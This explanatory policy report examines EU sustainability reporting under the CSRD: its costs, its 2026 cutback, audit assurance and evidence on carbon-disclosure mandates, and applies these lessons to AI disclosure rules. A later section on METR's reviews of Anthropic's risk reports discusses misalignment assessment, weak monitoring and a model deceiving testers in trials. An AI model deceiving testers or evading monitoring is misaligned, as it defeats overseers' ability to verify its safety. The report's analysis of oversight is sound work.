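EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) examined the 656 first-wave reports that EFRAG had identified by 20 April 2025, which averaged 115 pages. A year later the average was 95, but much of the fall came from a change in the sample, which included more Nordic companies. Among the 554 companies in both studies, the average fell only from 108 pages to 103. In the second year sustainability took up about a third of the annual report, and 6 per cent of companies provided a summary of it.

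Companies that followed the same standards produced very different reports. RSM, an accounting network, reported that in the first year about 10 per cent of companies judged all ten topics material and about 25 per cent judged four or fewer material. A materiality test should produce some of this variation, since a bank and a mine have different effects on the world. National habits seem to matter too. First-year reports averaged 233 pages in Spain and 91 in the Netherlands, and differences between industries probably can't explain that gap.

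Long reports did not always contain useful figures. EFRAG found that 13 per cent of companies that considered biodiversity a material topic disclosed metrics on it. For water the figure was 22 per cent, and almost no company broke its water figures down by river basin. A factory that draws a million litres a day from a dry river does more damage than one that draws the same amount from a large lake, but a company-wide total does not show the difference. An AI regime could have the same problem if a company reported one error rate for all its AI systems.

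The mandate produced some information that investors had been asking for. The share of companies that said they had a climate transition plan rose from 55 to 69 per cent in a year, and rose by the same 14 percentage points among the companies in both studies.

EFRAG read the reports with a generative AI system and had people check the results. Banks and investors can do the same, so a 100-page report is less of an obstacle than it was when the EU passed the law, though software can't compare figures that companies have left out.

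### What reporting cost

Most of the published cost figures are forecasts or survey answers. The Commission's staff paper took its averages from a 2022 study for EFRAG by the research groups CEPS and Milieu, completed two years before the standards applied to any company. EFRAG (2025) published a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancies Prometeia and Syntesia, which collected 170 survey responses and held 32 interviews in August and September 2025. Neither study used companies' accounts to measure spending.

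| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up reporting and audit | €47,100 per company, once | 2022 forecast |
| Preparing the report | €33,640 per company per year | 2022 forecast |
| Auditing the report | €56,350 per company per year | 2022 forecast |
| Both, for companies with more than 1,000 employees | €185,000 per company per year | Commission's assumption |
| All companies in the February 2025 proposal, under the old standards | €2.24 billion per year from 2029 | 2025 survey |

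On the 2022 figures, an average company would spend about €137,000 in its first year and €90,000 a year after that. The audit would account for more than 60 per cent of the recurring cost. These figures exclude what a company would have spent on sustainability reporting without the law. The added cost is the right measure of the burden, but it is hard to estimate because companies rarely separate it from their other reporting costs.

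The survey suggests somewhat higher costs. The February 2025 proposal would have left about 10,000 companies in scope. Dividing €2.24 billion among them gives €224,000 each, about a fifth more than the Commission assumed. Companies that had completed a first year of reporting knew more about the cost than forecasters did in 2022. However, they answered the survey while the EU was deciding how much to cut, which gave them a reason to estimate high.

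### How the EU cut the CSRD back

The argument for the cuts was that reporting requirements made European companies less competitive by imposing costs that their foreign competitors do not bear. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden". In the same report he described the move to a low-carbon economy as essential to Europe's long-term prosperity, so he did not reject the purpose of the CSRD.

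The Commission then set a target of reducing administrative costs by 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Cutting Red Tape, Preserving Standards* (2025) puts the target at €37.5 billion a year, out of an estimated €150 billion in administrative costs. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus package, and expected its changes to the CSRD to save about €3.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of the target. About €3.2 billion of this would come from exempting companies and the rest from asking fewer questions.

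The EU first delayed the entry of more companies into the regime. Its "stop-the-clock" directive, which took effect on 17 April 2025, postponed the second and third waves by two years, according to the European Commission. The delay did not help first-wave companies, which were already reporting. For them, the Commission adopted a separate measure extending temporary exemptions that had mostly applied to companies with up to 750 employees, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*.

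Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the main changes on 9 December 2025. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* reports that Parliament approved it a week later and the Council on 24 February 2026. Under *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, a company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in net turnover. The Commission must also consider whether inflation calls for a higher turnover threshold.

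The usual figure for the share of companies removed is about 80 per cent, but this describes the original proposal, which did not include the €450 million turnover test. Albuquerque (2025) gave the figure to Parliament a week before the deal, in *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission*. The staff paper estimated that about 3,000 companies had more than 1,000 employees but did not exceed that turnover. Excluding them leaves about 7,000 of the original 45,000 companies, so the final cut is closer to 84 per cent.

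The directive also limits requests to suppliers. A company with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to provide information beyond what a short voluntary standard covers, and a customer that asks for more must tell the company that it can refuse. The limit applies only to information the customer collects for its CSRD report. A carmaker, for example, can still ask for the same data for its own risk management, so some suppliers may receive about as many questionnaires as before.

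The simplified ESRS followed on 3 July 2026. *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (European Commission, 2026) says they have over 60 per cent fewer mandatory datapoints and should reduce each company's costs by over 30 per cent. The EU also abandoned its plan for sector standards because companies feared they would add more datapoints. It may publish sector guidance instead.

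The consultants estimate similar savings of 34 per cent, or €3.7 billion, from 2027 to 2031. They also expect companies to spend €161 million in 2027 on adjusting to the new rules, which offsets a quarter of that year's savings. Their 34 per cent is a better guide than the European Commission's figure of 44 per cent, which adds suppliers' savings to those of the reporting companies but divides the sum by the reporting companies' costs alone.

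### The objections and the Commission's reply

Investor groups objected that they would lose comparable data on thousands of companies. The European Central Bank was concerned that banks would lack information they need about the climate risks of the mid-sized companies they finance. In May 2025 it suggested keeping companies with 500 to 1,000 employees in scope under simpler standards. Civil society groups asked the Commission not to disadvantage companies that had already tried to comply, and some participants in its consultations preferred clearer guidance to another change in the law.

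The Commission published its proposal in the same season as the first reports, although some participants had asked it to base any revision on experience with those reports. Campaign groups complained that it had skipped the usual impact assessment and public consultation. The Commission replied that it had to act urgently and had set out its evidence in the staff paper. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that these shortcuts amounted to maladministration.

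The Commission replied to the concern about lost data that the companies still in scope generally have the largest impacts and can best afford to report. Other companies can use the voluntary standard, which gives banks and customers a common set of answers. When the deal was reached, the European Commission (2025) said the changes would ease the burden while upholding the law's original objectives.

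This reply is more convincing for large emitters than for mid-sized borrowers. A company with little to hide may welcome the voluntary standard, but a bank most needs information from the companies least likely to use it. The consultants expected little or no harm to users of the reports, though some users told them that having fewer datapoints could make the users' analysis less thorough. The savings are given in euros and the lost information is described mainly in words, so the net effect can't be calculated. The SEC's analysis of its climate rule had the same limitation.

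### Forty million answers or twenty-five thousand

A hypothetical AI regime that required 40,000 companies to answer 1,000 items each would collect 40 million answers. One that required 500 companies to answer 50 items each would collect 25,000, or 1,600 times fewer. The number of companies contributes more to the difference in this example, since it falls by a factor of 80 while the number of items per company falls by a factor of 20.

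The difference in cost would be smaller, because some of the work does not depend on the number of items. As a rough guide, if the revised ESRS's 60 per cent cut in datapoints saves 30 per cent of the cost, about half the cost is fixed. On that basis, suppose each company pays €50,000 a year to run the process, plus €50 per item.

| Hypothetical design | Cost per company | Total per year | What it misses |
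|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 40,000 companies | €100,000 | €4 billion | Little on paper, but readers may overlook what matters |
| 50 items, 40,000 companies | €52,500 | €2.1 billion | Detail about the most dangerous systems |
| 1,000 items, 500 companies | €100,000 | €50 million | Risks at the other 39,500 companies |
| 50 items, 500 companies | €52,500 | €26 million | Both the detail and the other companies |

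Removing 95 per cent of the disclosure items saves a little under half the total cost, while removing 99 per cent of the companies saves 99 per cent. A regulator worried about total cost should therefore look at the number of companies first, as the EU did.

A short list can still save a lot of money if it also simplifies the process. With 50 fixed questions, companies would not need a full materiality assessment. If that reduced each company's fixed cost to €10,000, asking all 40,000 companies would cost €500 million instead of €2.1 billion. An experiment by Nipper and colleagues on green revenue provides some evidence that investors respond to a few standard figures. However, participants had only a few facts about each company, so the experiment did not test whether an investor would use the thousandth item in a long report.

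The narrow design depends on picking the right 500 companies. Choosing the largest 500 would mostly bind those that already say the most about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Their estimate for the largest 1,000 implies that about 65 per cent of the next 900 acknowledged none.

Size is also a worse guide to AI risk than to emissions. Under the CSRD's new thresholds, an AI developer with 400 employees and €2 billion in turnover would be exempt, while a supermarket chain with 5,000 employees and the same turnover would have to report. A firm with 60 employees may sell diagnostic software to hundreds of hospitals. An AI regulator should therefore choose companies partly by what they build and where customers use it.

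Limits on what customers can ask of suppliers would need similar care. Climate questionnaires usually go from a large customer to a smaller supplier, so the EU limits these requests to protect the supplier. In AI, the customer is often the smaller company and needs test results from the developer. If the limit depended only on the supplier's size, a small developer of a risky system could refuse to give test results to a hospital that uses the system.

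Incident reports could cover part of what the narrow design misses. Suppose all 40,000 companies had to report serious AI incidents, one in a hundred had an incident each year, and each report cost €5,000. The reports would add €2 million a year to the €26 million, plus whatever companies spent on monitoring their systems. The regulator would learn about problems only after they happened, but it would learn from the reports which kinds of company to add to the full regime.

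### How the EU divides its AI rules

The EU's AI Act already separates a small group of model developers from a much larger group of companies that sell or use AI. It requires different information from each group, and much of that information goes to regulators.

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | The public |
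| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | The regulator on request; companies that build on the model get a separate version |
| Risk evaluations and serious incidents | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The regulator |
| Registration of high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit | Mostly the public |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Providers and users of certain systems | That person |

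The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Few companies train such models, so the total cost is small even if each one spends millions. A regulator can also ask for details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how testers got past a model's safeguards. However, investors and customers see little of the evidence under this arrangement.

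The Act's broader rules for high-risk systems have been delayed, much like the CSRD's second wave. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The narrower rules for general-purpose AI have so far stayed in force.

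Even when fully in force, the Act will not require a bank that uses a registered credit-scoring system to tell investors what would happen if the system failed.

### Would a narrow start have protected the CSRD?

Covering fewer companies would probably have helped protect the CSRD from being cut back. If it had covered only 500 of the largest companies, at a cost of €185,000 each, abolishing it would have saved about €93 million a year, or a quarter of one per cent of the EU's €37.5 billion savings target. The Commission would have had much less to gain from reopening the law, and small suppliers would have received fewer questionnaires.

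But a small regime can also lose support. New Zealand's mandate covered about 170 organisations, and the government still decided to exempt about half of them. The SEC narrowed its climate rule before adopting it, but later abandoned it. Narrowing the scope helps answer complaints about total cost, but it does much less to answer opponents who think the regulator should not require the disclosures at all.

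A permanently narrow CSRD would also have been less useful. A bank would have learned something from it about its largest borrowers, which often published sustainability reports already, but little about its mid-sized ones.

The CSRD's timetable may have done as much damage as its final size. Only the first wave has had to report, so the regime did start with a fraction of its intended companies. But the second wave was due to report on the 2025 financial year, which began before most of the first reports came out. Thousands of companies therefore had to start collecting data before anyone could learn which datapoints were useful or how much they cost to collect. The EU now requires the Commission to review whether the smaller scope provides enough data before it adds companies, and to consider a simplified regime for any it adds.

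An AI law could start the same way, by naming a first group of companies, requiring a public study of their first two rounds of reports, and letting the regulator require shorter reports from other companies if the study supports it. The regulator might never do so, because the companies next in line would lobby against it. If legislators instead promise a broad regime, they might later withdraw it. A second-wave company that spent the average €47,100 preparing for the CSRD, and then learned that it was exempt, has good reason to wait until the last moment to prepare next time.

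## Checking that reports are true

The EU forecast that the average CSRD company would spend more each year on auditing its report than on preparing it. A regulator may therefore want to leave out the audit to keep AI reports cheap, but companies have a stake in how their reports make them look. If nobody checks, a company can fill its report with boilerplate. It can also report selectively. For example, a bank could describe the AI system that worked and leave out the two it had to withdraw. Or a company can claim that its AI treats all customers fairly without ever comparing the results for different groups. A reader can recognise boilerplate from the text alone, but needs outside information to notice a missing system or an untested claim.

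### Cheap talk in climate reports

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and commit nobody to anything. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold applied it to most companies' support for the TCFD, because those companies reported mainly immaterial information. For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, they trained ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to climate text, to find the passages in company reports that answered the TCFD's recommendations. Hejrani's *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* describes the sample as 301 supporters, 53 of them American, between 2014 and 2019. The supporters' disclosure increased by only about 2.2 per cent after 2017.

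Hejrani's own study is more favourable to the TCFD. It used language models to measure climate disclosure in American annual reports from 2011 to 2023. Because annual reports have been getting longer in general, it compared the change among TCFD supporters with the change among non-supporters (a difference-in-differences method). After 2017, supporters increased their climate disclosure significantly more than non-supporters did. They disclosed more about governance, strategy and risk management, but there was no significant difference in metrics. When supporters expanded their disclosure, their shares tended to do better than expected in the three days around the filing. Hejrani found no such link for non-supporters.

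Both findings can be true. The first study ended in 2019, when the recommendations were two years old, and the TCFD's own reviews show rapid growth after that. The studies also measured different things. A company can write much more about climate and still leave out the information that would worry an investor. The supporters in Hejrani's study improved in the narrative parts of the template, where it is easiest to write a lot without revealing much. The result for metrics may have a more innocent explanation, because many American companies already had to report emissions to the government.

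The share-price result is evidence that investors learned something, but it doesn't show that they learned everything relevant, because companies with good news have more reason to expand their disclosure. Companies also chose whether to support the TCFD, and those that did may have been planning better reports anyway.

A follow-up, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), compared precise commitments with imprecise ones, or "cheap talk", in 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies. A pledge to halve 2020 emissions by 2030 is precise, while a commitment to "a sustainable future" is not. The study found that only targeted climate engagement, such as investors pressing a particular company, was associated with less cheap talk. Measuring precision is a better test than counting mentions of climate, though a company can still make a precise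 promise that it has no plan to keep.

Software also makes mistakes when it reads reports. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (Friederich, Kaack and colleagues, 2021) found that mentions of climate risk rose sharply after 2015 in the reports of 337 European companies. But on test data, the paper's model found only 42 per cent of the paragraphs that disclosed a risk, and about 30 per cent of the paragraphs it flagged did not disclose one. Newer models read much better, but they still can't tell from a report alone whether the company did what it describes.

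### When outsiders catch false claims

Journalists, campaigners and analysts do some of this checking without being asked. In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) studied whether mandatory ESG reporting helps these groups. They followed 7,939 companies in 53 countries that introduced mandates at different times. To identify misleading ESG claims, they used RepRisk, a database of incidents that the media and other outside groups have publicly flagged.

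The chance that RepRisk flagged a company for misleading claims in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9 per cent. It should have fallen if mandates deterred companies from misleading the public.

Detected cases can rise even when fewer companies mislead. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies make misleading claims, and outsiders catch 39 of them. A disclosure mandate then persuades 20 of the 100 to stop. It also gives outsiders standard figures to compare with the companies' advertising, so they catch 50 of the remaining 80. The share of companies caught rises from 3.9 to 5 per cent, although the number making misleading claims has fallen by a fifth.

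Akyildirim and colleagues looked at where the increase occurred to tell whether it reflected better detection or more greenwashing. It was concentrated among larger companies and those that analysts followed, and in countries with stronger institutions, freer media and more active civil society. Companies using the new reports to mislead people would do so mainly where nobody was watching, so this pattern suggests better detection. Government mandates had this effect, but stock exchange mandates did not show it in the same way. The increase also appeared among companies that had published sustainability reports before the mandate, so it didn't come only from more companies making claims.

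After reporting became mandatory, share prices fell more when a company was accused of making misleading claims, especially if the incident was severe, new and widely covered. This suggests that investors found the accusations more credible.

Akyildirim and colleagues conclude that mandates help outsiders uncover misrepresentation "rather than preventing it". The finding about detection is well supported. It is less certain that mandates don't prevent misrepresentation, because nobody can count the misleading claims that went undetected and, as the example above shows, better detection could hide a deterrent effect. Some of the increase may also reflect growing public interest in greenwashing, which could lead to both new laws and more accusations. A rise in claims about topics that a mandate did not cover is consistent with this explanation, although Akyildirim and colleagues read it as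 a sign of closer scrutiny.

An AI regulator should expect a similar rise in reported problems after a mandate begins, and should not treat it as proof of failure. It should also consider who will check the reports, because checking some claims requires access to the company. Independent researchers can test a released chatbot for bias and compare their results with the developer's report, but they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, or see how often staff ignored a warning from its monitoring system.

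### What an auditor checks

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor asks staff how they produced the information, looks for figures that seem odd, and follows up anything suspicious. The auditor then reports having found nothing to suggest the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level that applies to audited accounts, the auditor also tests the company's controls, traces a sample of figures back to the original records, and gives a positive opinion that the information is correct in all material respects.

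Suppose a bakery chain with 200 shops leaves the same 20 out of its emissions total every year. An auditor giving limited assurance might compare this year's total with last year's and see nothing unusual. An auditor giving reasonable assurance could pick 30 shops at random from the company's property records and check that each shop's gas bills were counted. That sample would include at least one of the omitted shops more than 95 per cent of the time.

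The climate regimes planned to start with the cheaper level and tighten it later.

| Information | First check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| CSRD report, original law | Limited assurance from the first report | Reasonable assurance, if the Commission found it feasible |
| CSRD report, after the 2026 amendment | Limited assurance | None planned |
| SEC climate rule: emissions of the largest filers | Limited assurance from the 2029 financial year | Reasonable assurance from 2033 |
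| SEC climate rule: emissions of other filers that had to report them | Limited assurance from 2031 | None |
| SEC climate rule: weather costs in the accounts | Reasonable assurance from the start, as part of the ordinary audit | The same |

The CSRD requires assurance of the whole sustainability report, including how the company decided what was material. The SEC would have required separate assurance only for emissions figures, and the largest companies would have published those figures for three years before anyone had to check them. A company's account of its climate strategy would have needed no assurance, though the company could still have been sued for misleading investors.

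Forecasts and scenarios are hard to assure at either level. An auditor can check a cement maker's emissions and the arithmetic of its future carbon bill, but nobody can confirm the carbon price the company assumes for 2035. The auditor can still ask whether the company uses the same price when deciding whether to build a new plant, and whether it tried a harsher scenario and left it out of the report.

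Judgements about risk are similarly hard to check, because no invoice or meter reading can show how severe a harm is. Completeness is also hard to check, because the auditor has to look for risks the company never wrote down. An auditor who fears blame for an omission may push the company to report everything, as the European Commission worried was happening under the CSRD.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

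AI developers' most important safety claims are judgements of this sort. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends its assessment of misalignment with a chain of eight claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that there is severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic has failed to notice. There is no agreed unit for measuring AI risk, so a reviewer has to judge the argument and evidence behind the claim.

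METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May it published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey whose answer options were too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

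The October review covered misalignment and reached a similar result. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore unlikely to last long, since a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

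The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was closer to limited than to reasonable assurance. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they did not trace the report's claims back to Anthropic's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

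Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and used it extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, but METR was allowed to tell them that evidence had been removed, and to list the kinds of important evidence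 it could and could not discuss.

The extra access also led to a more specific disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can check a report against a written threshold even when nobody can measure the overall risk.

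Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared a month before the new access terms, which dealt with the veto but left access to Anthropic's discretion. METR has published criticism despite these ties, but they could still affect how thoroughly it investigates, and readers have no way to tell whether they do.

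### The auditors due by 31 December

Outside checks are about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

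The AI auditors may start work a month before the standards for the controls are due, which is an awkward order. Those standards are also the companies' own, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting standards that apply to its competitors too. If one AI company requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour and another allows a week, both could pass.

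What an auditor can conclude also depends on the statement.

| Statement by a developer | What an auditor could do | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "The model deceived testers in 12 of 400 trials" | Inspect the logs and rerun a sample | Reasonable assurance |
| "Staff reviewed every serious alert within a day" | Trace a sample of alerts through the records | Reasonable assurance |
| "Our monitoring catches most dangerous behaviour" | Plant examples and count how many it catches | A catch rate for those examples only |
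| "The risk of catastrophe is very low" | Examine the argument and look for missing evidence | An expert opinion |

The published deadlines don't specify which of these the auditors must examine. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without assessing whether its models are safe. The company could then describe its AI as "independently audited", and many readers would assume the auditor had checked much more than it had. Each auditor should therefore publish the standard it applied, the level of assurance it gave, the access it received and the subjects it left out.

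Each company will hire its own auditor and presumably pay the bill. Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but laws restrict what else those firms can sell to the same client, regulators inspect their work, and investors can sometimes sue them. AI auditing has no comparable safeguards yet. The market is also tiny, and an auditor with only six potential clients has reason to avoid offending any of them.

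A board committee of independent directors could choose the auditor instead of the managers under review. But on the accord's timetable, the committee may not meet until a month after the hiring deadline. A stronger arrangement would have the companies pay into a common fund and a regulator assign the auditors, but this would need legislation or a further agreement.

### Telling an empty report from an informative one

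Most readers will never see an auditor's files, but they can learn a lot from the report itself. The checks below would identify many of the general answers that reviewers criticised in the first Hiroshima reports.

| Check | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Put a competitor's name in the sentence | It is still true | It is now false |
| Compare it with last year's report | The same text, although the company has replaced its main model | An explanation of what changed and why |
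| Look for bad news | Every test went well | A failed test, a missed target or a system the company withdrew |
| Find the basis for each figure | "99 per cent accurate" | The number and type of cases, and who chose them |
| Read the promises | "We will continue to strengthen oversight" | A named action, a date and an executive responsible for it |
| Look for gaps | No mention of anything withheld | What the company removed, why, and whether its conclusions depend on it |
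| Read the assurance statement | "Independently reviewed" | Who checked which pages, to what standard, with what access and at whose expense |

One empty answer means little, since the company may have had few events to report that year or a good reason for secrecy, but a report full of empty answers gives an investor almost nothing to use.

A company that knows these checks can write a report that passes most of them, inventing details if necessary. Readers can most safely rely on details that somebody outside the company could later prove wrong. If a bank reports that it reversed 3 per cent of its AI's loan refusals on appeal, its regulator can compare that figure with the appeal records. Readers can also compare the report with the company's other publications. If a developer warns investors that its model gives unreliable medical advice but its advertisements recommend the model to patients,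 at least one of the two documents is misleading.

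## Measuring what disclosure changed

A company can publish an accurate report every year without changing its behaviour. Saeri and colleagues' case for mandates assumes that companies do change, and they cite a British rule after which companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent. The Ninth Circuit also credited studies of this kind when it let California's Scope 1 and 2 rule stand. The conclusions that the 8 per cent figure can support depend on how researchers arrived at it.

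### Comparing two groups over time

Suppose companies emitted 100 units before a reporting rule and 87.4 after it. Fuel prices, recessions and better machinery could have caused some of that 12.6 per cent fall, so a difference-in-differences study compares the reporting companies with similar companies not covered by the rule. If the other companies' emissions fell from 100 to 95, the study assumes that the reporting companies would also have reached 95 without the rule. Their actual emissions of 87.4 are 8 per cent lower than 95, and the study attributes that 8 per cent to the rule.

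The estimate is accurate only if that assumption holds. If the reporting companies had already planned to replace old boilers and would have reached 90 anyway, the rule's true effect would be about 3 per cent. Researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the rule. A close match makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because some other event may have affected only one group in the year the rule began.

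### Emissions after the British mandate

In October 2013 Britain began requiring its listed companies to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. Most other European companies did not have to do this, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. All of them owned factories in the EU's emissions trading system, where a company needs a permit for every tonne it emits and accredited verifiers check the tonnage. The companies therefore calculated their Scope 1 (direct) emissions in the same way before and after Britain's disclosure rule. The study left out power stations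 because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in 2013. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

The rule revealed very little new information. Anyone could already look up each factory's emissions in a public register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies also gave emissions data to CDP. The annual report saved readers from having to find out which factories each company owned and add up their emissions. A rule that made companies disclose something previously secret might have a larger effect.

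The estimate depends on which years and factories are included. The two groups followed similar paths in the three years before the rule, but less so before that. When Downar and colleagues dropped the earlier years, their estimates ranged from about 5 to 10 per cent. They excluded factories that had shut down because they thought disclosure probably hadn't caused the closures. Counting every shutdown as an effect of the rule would raise the estimate to roughly 25 per cent. In a draft of the same paper, Downar and colleagues (2020) reported a cut of 14 to 18 per cent and a 9 per cent rise in production costs, so it helps to check which version a quoted figure comes from.

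The effect also seems to have faded. British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule applied and stayed lower for about two years, but then the gap between the groups closed. Either the British companies let their emissions rise again or the others caught up. The benefit to the climate may also have been smaller than the 8 per cent figure implies, because under the trading system a company that emits less can sell its spare permits to one that emits more.

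*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule, and its 2021 revision found a cut of about 16 per cent. The 2020 draft put the total cut at 14.8 per cent, broke it down by scope, and explained most of the gap between the two studies.

| Emissions | Jouvenot and Krueger, 2020 draft | Downar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 7.7% cut | About 8% cut |
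| Scope 2 | 18.9% cut | Not studied |
| Scope 3 | No significant change | Not studied |

The studies agree closely on Scope 1, and the larger total comes from Scope 2, which is harder to credit to disclosure. A factory that buys 10 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour reports 5,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions. If the grid's rate falls to 0.4 kilograms, the factory reports 4,000 tonnes, a 20 per cent cut, without having changed anything. From 2013, Britain's extra carbon charge gave power producers a reason to lower that rate, which is why Downar and colleagues measured only Scope 1.

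Jouvenot and Krueger had a larger sample, of 163 British and 356 other European companies, but used self-reported emissions. The highest-emitting third of the British companies cut their emissions by about 19 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, while the lowest-emitting third did not cut theirs. All the companies in the sample had published figures for 2010, so the result does not come from companies that began reporting only when they had to.

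In the London School of Economics review *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, Witney (2026) calls the British evidence convincing but does not treat it as proof. Tang and Demeritt, whose paper the review covers, are more sceptical. They followed 139 companies and found that about three-quarters continued on a rising or falling path between 2012 and 2015. This is compatible with an average effect of 8 per cent, which would be hard to see in any one company's figures. Witney describes the reductions as one-off but persistent, which is hard to reconcile with the fading effect that Downar and colleagues found.

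Witney also points out that the British studies provide no evidence that mandates reduce Scope 3 emissions. The rule did not require companies to report these emissions, so the lack of evidence doesn't suggest that such a mandate would fail. The 8 per cent cut applies only to Scopes 1 and 2, and *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a CDP estimate that Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times as large as those two together. For a company with that ratio, an 8 per cent cut in Scopes 1 and 2 would lower total emissions by about 0.6 per cent.

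### Results in other countries

The United States provides the best test of the effect of publication itself. Since 2010 its Environmental Protection Agency has required large industrial sites, most of them emitting more than 25,000 tonnes a year, to measure and report their emissions, but it did not publish the first figures until January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions for years. The American sites cut emissions by 7.9 per cent after publication. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), Tomar says that companies did not make the cuts just by producing less or moving work abroad, and that newly reporting companies invested more.

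A company can cut emissions at one site without cutting them overall. Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants reporting under the same American programme lowered their emission rates by 7 per cent, but they found no reduction at company level. Companies that owned both large and small plants had shifted emissions to the small ones, which fell below the reporting threshold. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, emission rates at these exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Bauckloh, Pioch and two co-authors (2022) also found that the programme improved companies' carbon intensity but did not reduce their absolute emissions.

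Developers could respond the same way to an AI rule with a threshold. If they had to publish test results only for models above a certain size, they could move risky uses to smaller models.

French law went further than British or American law. Since 2012 it has required companies with more than 500 employees, listed or not, to publish their emissions and a plan for reducing them. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only 53 per cent of 2,124 unlisted companies had filed even one report between 2014 and 2021. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file. In 2015 the government introduced a €1,500 fine for not filing, but the study found no sign that anyone enforced the requirement.

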